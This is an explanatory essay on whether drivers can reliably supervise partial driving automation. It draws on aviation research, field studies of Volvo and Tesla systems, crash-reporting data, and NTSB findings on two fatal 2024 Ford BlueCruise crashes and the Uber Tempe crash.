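Casner and colleagues found that pilots who reported airline practice in handling puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulated failures than those who didn't, although a modest benefit would have been easy to miss with only 16 pilots. The researchers suspected that the training covered too few kinds of failure. Manual-flying practice may also train the wrong skills. Pilots who follow the flight director by hand and let the computer navigate mainly exercise the skills that fade least.

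Having pilots talk about where they are and where they are going is a simpler remedy and looks more promising. Casner and Schooler describe a 2006 experiment by Casner in which even perfunctory conversation of this kind reversed the loss of awareness that came with advanced navigation displays. Talking gives people something to do, unlike an instruction to pay attention.

### From the cockpit to the car

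Pilots must pass medical checks and complete training on each type of airliner they fly, with regular tests afterwards, while a driver needs a license and a subscription to use BlueCruise. Some of the pilots' errors in supervising automation came from tasks that drivers don't have, such as diagnosing a failed airspeed system, so those errors are weaker evidence about drivers. Missed events and wandering minds are stronger evidence that ordinary drivers can't supervise automation reliably either, because these lapses aren't specific to flying and long experience did not prevent them in pilots.

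Cars share some of aviation's problems with modes. Ford's adaptive cruise control normally slows down for vehicles ahead, but at highway speed it doesn't slow down for stationary ones, and the manual leaves out this exception. The Asiana pilot's autothrottle also normally controlled speed, except in a situation that the documentation explained badly. Asiana had a training department that could have taught him the exception, but drivers have to learn about such exceptions from the carmaker or discover them on the road.

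Most supervising drivers also lack a second person whose job is to watch. A passenger may shout a warning but has no duty to keep watch. It is unclear how much a second person helps. In Skitka's second study, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked together, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. But the second student in each pair was also busy with multiplication problems, and the pairs were students who had just met, not trained crews. All three crashes happened with more than one pilot in the cockpit, but accident reports understate how useful copilots are, because a copilot who catches a mistake in time usually prevents the accident.

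Drivers' greatest disadvantage compared with pilots is that they have less time to respond. The Eastern crew had several minutes to notice that they were descending. A driver at 70 mph who first sees a stopped car 600 feet ahead will reach it in under six seconds. When Mosier and colleagues pressed pilots to diagnose a problem quickly, the pilots searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Some failures in flight are also sudden, especially near the ground, but a plane at cruising altitude usually has miles of empty air around it, while a car on a highway may be a few feet from the next lane.

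In other ways, drivers are better off. They can usually see the hazard through the windshield instead of inferring it from instruments that might be wrong. The right response is often just to brake, whereas a plane has to keep flying until it lands. If drivers are like pilots, their basic control skills should also last well, even with less practice. A driver who is already looking at the stopped car therefore probably has an easier job than the Air France crew did.

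Carmakers can also use a camera to track the supervisor's eyes, which airlines generally don't do. Such a camera could have detected that a crew was looking at a landing gear light instead of the altimeter. It would be less useful for detecting the unrelated thoughts that pilots reported in Casner and Schooler's study.

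## Do drivers pay less attention when the car steers?

Researchers have found that many drivers pay less attention once they are used to partial automation. To study this, they lent ordinary people cars fitted with cameras for weeks at a time. Much of this work comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, and the AgeLab at MIT. The effect varies a lot between groups of drivers, and there is much less evidence about whether it leads to crashes.

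### A month in a Volvo

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported on 20 Massachusetts drivers who each had a car for a month. Ten drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system meant to be used with hands on the wheel. IIHS later found errors in its coding of the Volvo video, so it recoded all the footage and set aside the Range Rover data, which had not gone through the same checks. In the corrected results, the Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

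The second number sounds alarming partly because people rarely take both hands off the wheel when they are steering. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalyzed data from these ten drivers together with 19 others. In the second half of the month, the original ten had both hands off the wheel 0.6% of the time when driving manually and 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist. Odds are the share of time spent doing something divided by the share spent not doing it. The odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 to 88. They were about 10 times as high as in the drivers' first two weeks with Pilot Assist, so IIHS's correction seems to have mixed up the two comparisons.

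Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the research, so the 29 drivers fell into three groups. Group A drove before either update, Group B after the first, which made the automated steering more continuous, and Group C after the second, which changed the hands-on-wheel warnings. The analysts recorded how often the drivers used their eyes and hands for something else, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. The table gives the percentage of highway driving time they spent on such activities.

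| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B started out more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, then became less careful. In Group B, the odds of distraction in the second half were 3.3 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. In Group A, the difference in the second half was small enough to be chance. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist throughout the month. In the first two weeks, these distractions lasted 19 seconds on average, long enough to travel about 1,800 feet at 65 mph, compared with 10 seconds in manual driving.

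These percentages are less reliable than they look. Groups A and B together used Pilot Assist for less than six hours of the highway driving analyzed, and Group B's 24.7% comes from only about 36 minutes. Both groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it only in the second half of the month, though IIHS's summary of the study, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), reported that pattern for all three groups. Averaged over all their hours, Groups A and B were distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist, compared with 14% and 12% in manual driving. Drivers can also do some of the activities, such as holding a phone or eating a sandwich, while watching the road.

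The comparison with adaptive cruise control gives some reason to think automated steering reduces drivers' attention. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the ten original Volvo drivers were no more disengaged with cruise control alone than in manual driving, and sometimes less. In the larger study, two groups were more distracted with cruise control than without it for half of the month. Group B's odds of distraction were twice as high in the second half, and Group C's were 23% higher in the first. Both increases were smaller than the same groups' increases with Pilot Assist. Someone who still has to steer has a reason to look at the road every few seconds, even if the car controls its own speed.

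Group C's distraction is harder to explain. These drivers did more than twice as much highway driving as either of the other groups. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that spending so much time on roads where the system worked well made them relax sooner. But Group C also received different training. Groups A and B heard mostly about the system's limits, from Volvo's scripts, while Group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. The software, the training and the amount of driving all differed, so it's unclear from the study which one mattered. If the training did, the people who introduce a driver to the system share some responsibility for how closely the driver watches it.

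### A month in a Tesla

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers respond to repeated reminders to pay attention. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked for the driver's hands by sensing force on the steering wheel. If it sensed none for too long, it displayed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds. Finally, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

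The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They responded to 98% of the warnings during the first, silent stage, taking about three seconds on average.

Over the four weeks, first-stage warnings rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers were learning how long they could ignore a warning before it escalated. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of warnings in the first week, but only 43% by the fourth. Around the warnings, they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and some nudged the wheel with a knee. According to IIHS's president, David Harkey, a system can train people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

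These people were alert enough to respond quickly, so the change looks more like a skill than the vigilance decrement that Mackworth found. However, the warnings weren't a good test of attention. In about half of the cases that analysts could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. A driver who gets a warning every few miles, often while doing what the car requires, could reasonably conclude that the warnings are a nuisance to get rid of.

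One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, three others accounted for the remaining four, and ten had none. The average therefore masks large differences between drivers, and with only 14 of them, 12 of them men, it is a poor guide to Tesla owners in general. The researchers analyzed only the driving around warnings and had no manual driving for comparison, so the study shows how people adapt to warnings rather than how closely they watch the road overall.

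In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) recorded 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after the owners switched on Autopilot, their glances down and at the center screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of driving with no hands on the wheel increased by 32%. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* used glances from 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off. InsideEVs reported that these drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on, and made fewer off-road glances that help with driving.

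The word "immediately" matters for deciding whom to blame. If attention faded only after half an hour of watching, drivers could say they had been asked to do something people can't do. They can't use this excuse for looking down as soon as the car starts steering, although they may still have been misled about what the car can handle.

### Looking without reacting

Even drivers who keep their eyes on the road don't always respond to what is there. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 people drive on a test track with a system that was highly reliable but needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the system did not respond to it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.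 Explicit instructions about the system's limits didn't prevent the crashes either.

Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the obstacle but didn't understand that they needed to act. The car had handled everything for half an hour, and they seem to have expected it to handle this too. People on a test track may also assume that the researchers wouldn't let them get hurt, and some drivers would choose to run over a garbage bag. Still, the finding is a serious problem for any rule that equates attention with looking ahead. A driver monitoring system that checks only the eyes and hands would have classified these drivers as attentive until they hit the obstacle.

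Drivers may also be unaware that they have become slower to react. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which people covered about six kilometers in a driving simulator, with and without automation. With automation, they rated their awareness of the situation higher, but the car traveled farther before they reacted to hazards. This was true of both foreseeable hazards, such as a vehicle with its turn signal on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

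Six kilometers takes only a few minutes, so hours of monotony can't explain this result. The university's account doesn't include the size of the delay, and a simulated pedestrian is less frightening than a real one. But if the same thing happens on the road, drivers can't rely on how alert they feel to judge when to take over. They would also be less reckless than they appear, because someone who looks away believing they are fully aware of the traffic has misjudged their own attention and is not necessarily knowingly risking other people's lives.

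### Evidence that drivers keep watching

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) found less cause for concern. In this University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 30 people with no experience of partial automation each drove one of five models from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan. They drove on a straight, busy highway and a winding mountain highway, with the automation on and off and a researcher in the car. They then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

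The researchers taped a small device to each driver's arm to measure how much attention driving took up. The device vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly and miss more vibrations when driving takes more of their attention. By this measure, drivers gave more attention to driving with the automation on than with it off. After the weeks of commuting, they gave significantly less attention to driving under automation on the simpler highway. Recordings of their brain activity showed no sign that partial automation reduced their attention or workload.

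This is good evidence against the idea that people stop paying attention whenever a car steers itself. However, a slow response to the vibration shows only that the driver's mind is on something else, which could be the dashboard icons or worry about what an unfamiliar car will do next. Supervising could therefore take more effort than driving and still not help anyone notice a stopped car sooner.

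The commuting data are also mixed. Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, less often when the road was demanding, and were no more tired or fidgety with it on. They did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks passed, but the increase did not depend on whether the automation was on, so it may have come from getting used to the car. The Volvo study somewhat supports this explanation, since Groups A and C became more distracted in manual driving too. But the Utah cars issued more warnings as drivers gained experience, and the drivers reported doing more unrelated things under automation and growing more comfortable letting their minds wander.

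*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019) studied owners who used Autopilot for about a third of their miles. It examined how they took over from the system in difficult situations and found that they remained "functionally vigilant," meaning they were ready to take over when needed, whether or not they had been watching the whole time. This is a more sensible standard than constant staring, because even good drivers look at mirrors and signs. But a study of moments when drivers took over is not well suited to finding moments when they should have and didn't. The paper attributes the drivers' vigilance partly to Autopilot being imperfect often enough to keep them from trusting it too much. If so, their vigilance might not last as the software improves.

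### Why the studies disagree

The Utah and Volvo studies have different headline results, but in both, people new to the system were at first more careful with it on than off, and this extra care faded over the following weeks. The main exception is Group C, whose drivers were distracted from the start. Strayer and colleagues point out that the technology's novelty may have kept drivers engaged in earlier experiments that found no effect.

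Driving conditions also affect what drivers do. Morando's *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* found that glances depended closely on the lighting and whether the driver was following another car, as well as on the automation. Since drivers choose when to use partial automation, and often choose an easy road, comparing their driving with and without it partly compares easy roads with hard ones. A driver might both pick up a phone and switch on the automation because the highway is empty. The Utah experiment avoided this problem by assigning people to drive the same highways with and without automation, but a researcher sat in the car, which probably discouraged them from checking their messages.

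The studies also measured different things, and no measure captures everything that supervision requires. A driver eating a sandwich while watching the road would count as distracted in the Volvo study but might do well in a test of hazard recognition. Some of Victor's drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it. On balance, the evidence suggests that many people watch less closely as partial automation becomes familiar, especially on easy highways, but the studies included too few drivers to estimate how many people do this or how much less closely they watch.

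### Does less attention mean more crashes?

Less attention would normally mean more crashes, but partial automation could also prevent some, for example by keeping a tired driver in the lane. The Volvo and Tesla field trials were too small to show which effect is larger. Together they covered about 21,000 miles, and US drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every half a million miles.

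A 2024 IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino, which the NTSB describes, found that vehicles with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than the same or similar vehicles with only crash avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. The study covered Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, and accounted for differences such as headlight quality. IIHS reported in 2020 that neither field tests nor an analysis of insurance claims had found a safety benefit from adding lane centering, although field tests suggested that adaptive cruise control might have one.

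These results count against the claim that partial automation makes driving safer, but they don't show that it makes driving more dangerous. They compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, and owners may seldom turn it on. In the Volvo trial, Groups A and B used Pilot Assist for only 7% and 10% of their highway time. If a system is on for 10% of a car's miles and makes crashes 50% more likely during those miles, the car's overall crash rate rises by only about 5%. A study could easily miss an increase or decrease of that size. The cars are also old. Newer systems may be better at steering and at monitoring the driver, but they may also make drivers more likely to believe they don't need to steer or pay attention.

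Carmakers have far more data, but their published comparisons are hard to interpret. Tesla's safety reports compare the miles driven per crash with Autopilot on and off, and with the US average. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that cars crash once in 2 million miles on highways and once in 500,000 miles on city streets, and that the automation has no effect. If drivers use it only on highways, and 80% of their miles with it off are on city streets, they will drive 2 million miles per crash with it on and about 590,000 with it off. The system would then appear to make driving more than three times as safe. Comparisons with the national average have further problems, because newer cars have better brakes and crash avoidance features, their owners may drive differently, and a company may define a crash differently from the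 police.

Ford's numbers could also give a misleading crash rate, because the company didn't have a reliable way of finding out when its cars crashed. It filed reports of 35 crashes involving partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025. Dividing the billion hands-free miles Ford had counted by the autumn of 2026 by those 35 crashes gives only one crash about every 29 million miles, but the two numbers cover different periods.

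### What US crash reports leave out

Since July 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule applies if someone died or went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, a tow truck removed a vehicle, or the crash involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about, and some know about many more than others.

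By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. The next two manufacturers had reported 99 and 60, and nine had reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported from data its cars sent to the company. By contrast, Ford's system for collecting data from its cars did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. Ford learned of one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024 from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the other when the NTSB contacted it about a month later.

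Other manufacturers' low numbers are therefore weak evidence that their systems are safer. In a study of nine major carmakers, not including Tesla, 54% of 2023 models had lane centering, so these companies should have had many crashes to report. The NTSB concluded that the database is probably missing crashes it should include, and recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to automatically notify their manufacturer of crashes.

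Automatic reporting may not account for Tesla's whole lead. A rough calculation from the NTSB's percentages suggests that Tesla would still have a little over half of the crashes if those reported through car data were excluded. Its owners may use partial automation much more than other drivers do, or its system may be involved in more crashes per mile. The reports aren't enough to tell, because they don't include the number of miles driven with each system on.

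The public records are also incomplete. According to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, Tesla withholds the software version and its descriptions of the crashes, so readers can't tell whether a driver was using Autopilot or the more capable system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the same ambiguity in redacted federal filings. Even a report that establishes the automation was on doesn't show that it caused the crash or that the driver wasn't watching.

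Crash investigators need recordings from the car to establish what the driver and the system were doing, but no US regulation requires cars to record whether partial automation is on. After one of the 2024 crashes, the NTSB found that the BlueCruise module had recorded nothing of the crash, and the data sent to Ford ended five and a half minutes before the impact. In the other car, the module had saved only the last two seconds before the crash. Without Ford's help, the NTSB could not have retrieved the available data or established that BlueCruise was on. Ford therefore controlled access to much of the evidence about what its system and its customers had done, even though it had an interest in the outcome of the investigation.

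## What happened in crashes where neither car nor driver reacted?

The two Fords were in hands-free mode at night, each travelling at more than 70 mph, when they hit stopped cars in their lanes. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before impact. The recordings had gaps, but the NTSB recovered enough data from one of the Fords to show where its driver was looking for the last five seconds.

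### San Antonio, February 24, 2024

A 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston after visiting a friend in San Antonio. He had bought his Mustang Mach-E new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. At 9:48 p.m., about half an hour into the trip, he was heading east on Interstate 10 at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. BlueCruise was on, and he was following the navigation system's directions to a charging station.

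A 1999 Honda CR-V was standing in the center lane. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment, high enough to make some people lose consciousness. A woman in a Chevrolet reached the Honda first and avoided it with a quick lane change. Some 5 to 15 seconds later, by her estimate, she saw the Ford in her mirror as it hit the Honda. The Honda overturned and its driver died. The Ford's driver had minor injuries, and police saw no signs of intoxication in him.

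He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the navigation screen. He had an obvious reason to say this, but he may also have believed it, like the people in the Macquarie simulator who felt more aware with automation on but reacted later.

The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. At least some of its lights were probably on, although neither he nor the woman remembered seeing any. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could have recognized the danger and at least started to avoid it. The woman avoided the Honda without even using cruise control, but only narrowly, so it evidently surprised someone doing all her own driving too.

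### The last five seconds

The driver monitoring system recorded the direction of the man's gaze five times a second. The distances in this table are based on an assumed constant speed of 74.7 mph, the car's speed at impact.

| Where he looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda when the look began |
|---|---|---|
| Center screen | 1.4 seconds | 548 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 394 feet |
| Center screen | 1.6 seconds | 351 feet |
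| Road | 0.4 seconds | 175 feet |
| Center screen | 1.0 second | 131 feet |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 22 feet |

In five seconds the car covered 548 feet (167 meters), including 438 feet (134 meters) while he was looking at the screen. (Elsewhere the NTSB puts his looks at the road at no more than 0.4 seconds in total, but the sequence it lists adds up to one second.)

By this point he had almost no room to stop. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after a short glance inside the car, and 2 seconds after a glance longer than 1.6 seconds. With a response time of 1.5 seconds and very hard braking, a car at this speed needs about 370 feet to stop. He could just have stopped in time if he had recognized the Honda at the start of his first look at the road. If he had recognized it at the start of his second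 look, he would have been about 11 feet away by the time he touched the brake. He might still have been able to swerve for a short time after it was too late to stop.

He was also unlikely to recognize anything in looks that short. In another experiment, people briefly watched footage of road scenes, 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. People do much better when they expect frequent hazards, but a driver on a nearly empty highway at ten at night doesn't expect a parked car in the center lane.

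He had a better chance a few seconds earlier. The system had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it, when the Honda was about 880 feet ahead and in plain view. Each warning meant he had been looking away continuously for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. He presumably looked up after the second one, since the warnings escalate until the camera detects that the driver is looking at the road. He then went back to the screen. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. The monitoring system had apparently made him look up while he still had room to stop, but he didn't notice the Honda.

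The recording is independent evidence of his inattention, but it shows where he looked, not why, and people who steer for themselves also look at maps. But few of them would look away for five seconds at 75 mph, because the car would probably drift out of its lane. The NTSB's conclusion that he was relying on the automation too much is therefore reasonable. The agency also thought that he understood the system and its limitations. He probably knew that he was supposed to supervise it, but he couldn't have learned from the owner's manual that, above 65 mph, its cruise control ignores stationary cars.

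### A timer that kept starting over

Each time the driver looked at the road, even the last time, he looked long enough to reset the system's five-second clock. In the five seconds before the crash, the clock reached 1.4 seconds, then 1.6, then 1.0, and started over each time. The driver was looking at the screen for 80% of this period, but the system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning.

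His last three glances at the screen were each shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for designing in-car devices. They were dangerous because they came so close together. A camera can register in a fifth of a second that someone's eyes have moved to the windshield, but that person needs longer to work out that the car ahead is standing still. The NTSB concluded that a timer that resets this easily does not effectively prevent distraction, and recommended that Ford's new cars count repeated short glances together, as Europe's car safety ratings already require.

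A system that added up the Ford driver's glances could have kept warning him or slowed the car down. That still might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford driver had already received two warnings in the previous half minute and had gone back to the screen after both.

### Why the car did not brake

Ford's 65 mph rule prevented BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control from slowing down for the Honda. Automatic emergency braking was switched on and has no such rule, but it did not activate either. It brakes only when the radar and camera data together indicate a real hazard with high confidence. Carmakers are reluctant to trigger it on radar alone because of the same risk of braking for a bridge.

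Nobody knows whether the Ford's sensors detected the Honda, because the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power. The NTSB could not determine why the data was missing, but noted that the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards.

Ford told investigators that its balance between missed hazards and false alarms was consistent with the rest of the industry. This is a fair defense of the braking system. The Mach-E did well in the US government's tests of automatic braking, in which cars approached a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph. Ford's argument is less convincing as a defense of allowing hands-free driving at 80 mph, since Ford knew that at such speeds the driver would often be the only one able to respond to a stopped car.

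Braking can save a life even when it doesn't prevent a collision. From September 2029, a new federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least to start braking for one at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. That would reduce the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%, according to a study of US crashes that the NTSB cites. But the standard doesn't specify how much a car traveling faster than 62 mph must slow down, so actual cars may not do this well.

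### Philadelphia, March 3, 2024

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was traveling in a Ford at about 72 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the speed limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra, which hit the Prius. The crash killed the driver of the Prius, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the driver of the Elantra, who was getting out of his car.

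The NTSB estimated that the woman's blood alcohol level was between 0.14 and 0.19. Pennsylvania law presumes impairment at 0.08. She also had traces of cannabis in her blood, which may have impaired her further. She told the police that the car had been in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph.

The driver had received a warning to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the driver monitoring system recorded with high confidence that she was looking ahead and paying attention. But a picture its camera took two seconds before the impact shows her holding something that looks like a phone. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators never obtained the phone to check whether she was using an app. When they examined a parked car of the same model, they found that the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking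 at an object in the same line of sight. They concluded that she had probably been using her phone, and that the system would have allowed this without a warning.

This time the module recorded what the sensors detected. Two seconds before the crash, they were still tracking a car ahead that had just swerved around the Elantra. They detected the Elantra itself only 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 49 feet, and gave it a confidence score of zero, when automatic braking requires a score of five. The system requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, too late to help even if it sounded.

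At the Ford's speed, the road layout gave the driver about five seconds to see the Elantra, or less if the swerving car blocked her view. At 45 mph, she would have had nearly eight seconds, and the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help. Ford has a version of cruise control that follows speed limits, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it, and this driver evidently did. Even with it on, she could have set it to exceed the limit by 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph in this work zone.

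The San Antonio crash is more useful for judging partial automation, because the driver in the other crash was drunk, speeding and holding a phone, and could easily have hit the Elantra even in a car without automation. The NTSB inferred that she relied too much on the automation, partly from how she held the phone, but it could not find out how much experience she had with BlueCruise.

### What the official causes include

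The NTSB determines "probable causes" to prevent further accidents, not to assign fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its choice of causes still matters because a cause that appears in the official statement is much harder for a company or driver to dismiss. The agency had previously investigated four crashes of Teslas with Autopilot on. The table summarizes the probable cause and contributing factors it gave for each crash.

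| Crash | What happened | The supervising driver | The system and its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016 | Tesla hit a truck crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died | Inattention due to overreliance | Design allowed long disengagement |
| Culver City, California, 2018 | Tesla hit a parked fire truck, with no injuries | Inattention, overreliance, use contrary to Tesla's guidance | Design allowed disengagement |
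| Mountain View, California, 2018 | Tesla steered out of its lane into a barrier, and its driver died | Distraction, probably by a phone game, and overreliance | Limits of the steering system, ineffective driver monitoring |
| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019 | Tesla hit a truck crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died | Inattention due to overreliance | Design allowed disengagement and use on unsuitable roads |
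| San Antonio, 2024 | Ford hit a stopped car, and that car's driver died | Distraction, probably by the navigation screen, due to overreliance | Inability to detect and respond to the stopped car |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Ford hit a stopped car, and two people outside their cars died | Alcohol, speeding, probable phone use, overreliance and misuse | Speed control that permitted excessive speed |

The agency included the supervising driver's overreliance on the system in the probable cause of all six crashes. In the four earlier crashes, all involving Teslas, it also included a design that let drivers disengage from driving, or monitoring that failed to detect this. It left driver monitoring out of the probable cause in both Ford crashes, although it sharply criticized Ford's monitoring elsewhere in the same report. In both Florida crashes, the probable cause also included the truck driver's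 failure to yield.

One possible reason is that Ford's monitoring was better than Tesla's had been. On the Williston trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the car sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB called Ford's use of a camera an improvement over relying on the steering wheel alone. Even so, anyone who reads only the probable cause of the San Antonio crash learns that the driver was distracted, but not that the car had classified him as attentive. That makes the driver look worse, and Ford better, than the full findings do.

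The NTSB (2026) put more emphasis on companies and regulators when it announced those findings. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said, "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology," and called on manufacturers and federal regulators to make sure the technology keeps people safe. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA set requirements for driver monitoring, and that the Department of Transportation issue guidelines for designing partial automation.

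### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive itself, unlike the partly automated cars that carmakers sell. But Uber employed a person to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over when necessary, which is very close to what a driver supervising a partly automated car does.

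The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's setup also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own system was in control. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the agency's 2019 report gave her resulting failure to monitor the road as the immediate cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor oversight of its operators, and lack of adequate measures against their complacency, and attributed these to the company's safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg was impaired and crossing outside a crosswalk.

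Herzberg's death shows that paying people to supervise a car doesn't ensure that they do it. But an employer can train its operators, review video of their work, and put a second person in the car, as Uber had done before it switched to single operators. A carmaker that sells partial automation to the public can do much less of this, so it has to rely more on the design of the car.

### Drifting off and deliberate misuse

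The NTSB distinguishes between drivers who disengage unintentionally, for example when their minds wander because too little is happening, and drivers who intentionally misuse the system by texting or watching videos. Its clearest example of misuse is the Mountain View driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. It also treats the Philadelphia crash as misuse.

The San Antonio driver doesn't fit either description well. He may have been fully absorbed in directions, but the car itself was displaying them, and looking at directions is a normal part of driving. He chose to look at the screen, but nothing suggests that he decided to stop supervising the car. The NTSB says his disengagement was within the limits that Ford's monitoring allowed. Because he got no warning in the last few seconds, he might reasonably have thought he was looking up often enough, though the two warnings he had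 just received weaken this excuse.

For some of the other crashes, there is too little evidence to tell drift from misuse. In its earlier investigations other than Mountain View, the NTSB inferred that drivers were disengaged because they did not respond to an obvious hazard that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. This is good evidence that the drivers were not supervising the car properly, but the record would have been the same whether a driver was daydreaming, reading messages, or looking at the hazard and expecting the car to brake. The last explanation is plausible because some drivers in Victor's test-track experiment hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

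### Ford's response

Ford responds that investigators found no defect. The NTSB did rule out mechanical problems in both cars, and the cruise control didn't slow for the Honda because of how Ford had designed it. If a defect is a part that doesn't work as intended, Ford has a strong case. But the agency was criticizing the design, which can be dangerous even when a car works as its maker intended.

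The NTSB listed several "deficiencies" in BlueCruise. Drivers could turn off automatic emergency braking while using it, use it without the cruise control that follows speed limits, set that cruise control to 20 mph over the limit, and drive hands-free through work zones with reduced limits. The first of these did not matter in the two crashes, because emergency braking was on in both cars. The NTSB asked Ford to correct the emergency braking settings, speed settings and driver monitoring in its new vehicles. The recommendations do not cover cars that Ford has already sold, such as the two that crashed.

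### When the driver presses the accelerator

Complacency doesn't explain every crash that involves partial automation. In a 2026 crash in Texas, the agency found that the driver of a Tesla had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. Someone who is watching too little would normally do nothing, like the drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia. (The Philadelphia car's module specifically recorded that the driver had not overridden the system with the accelerator before the impact.)

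A driver might press the accelerator because they want to go faster, because they mistake it for the brake, or because they think the car is being too cautious. All of these can happen while the driver is paying attention. Complacency could still play a part if the driver expected the car to brake for hazards anyway, but investigators would need separate evidence of this. NHTSA can also record a crash like this as involving partial automation, even though the driver was controlling the car's speed.

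## Can anyone be fairly blamed when a supervised machine causes harm?

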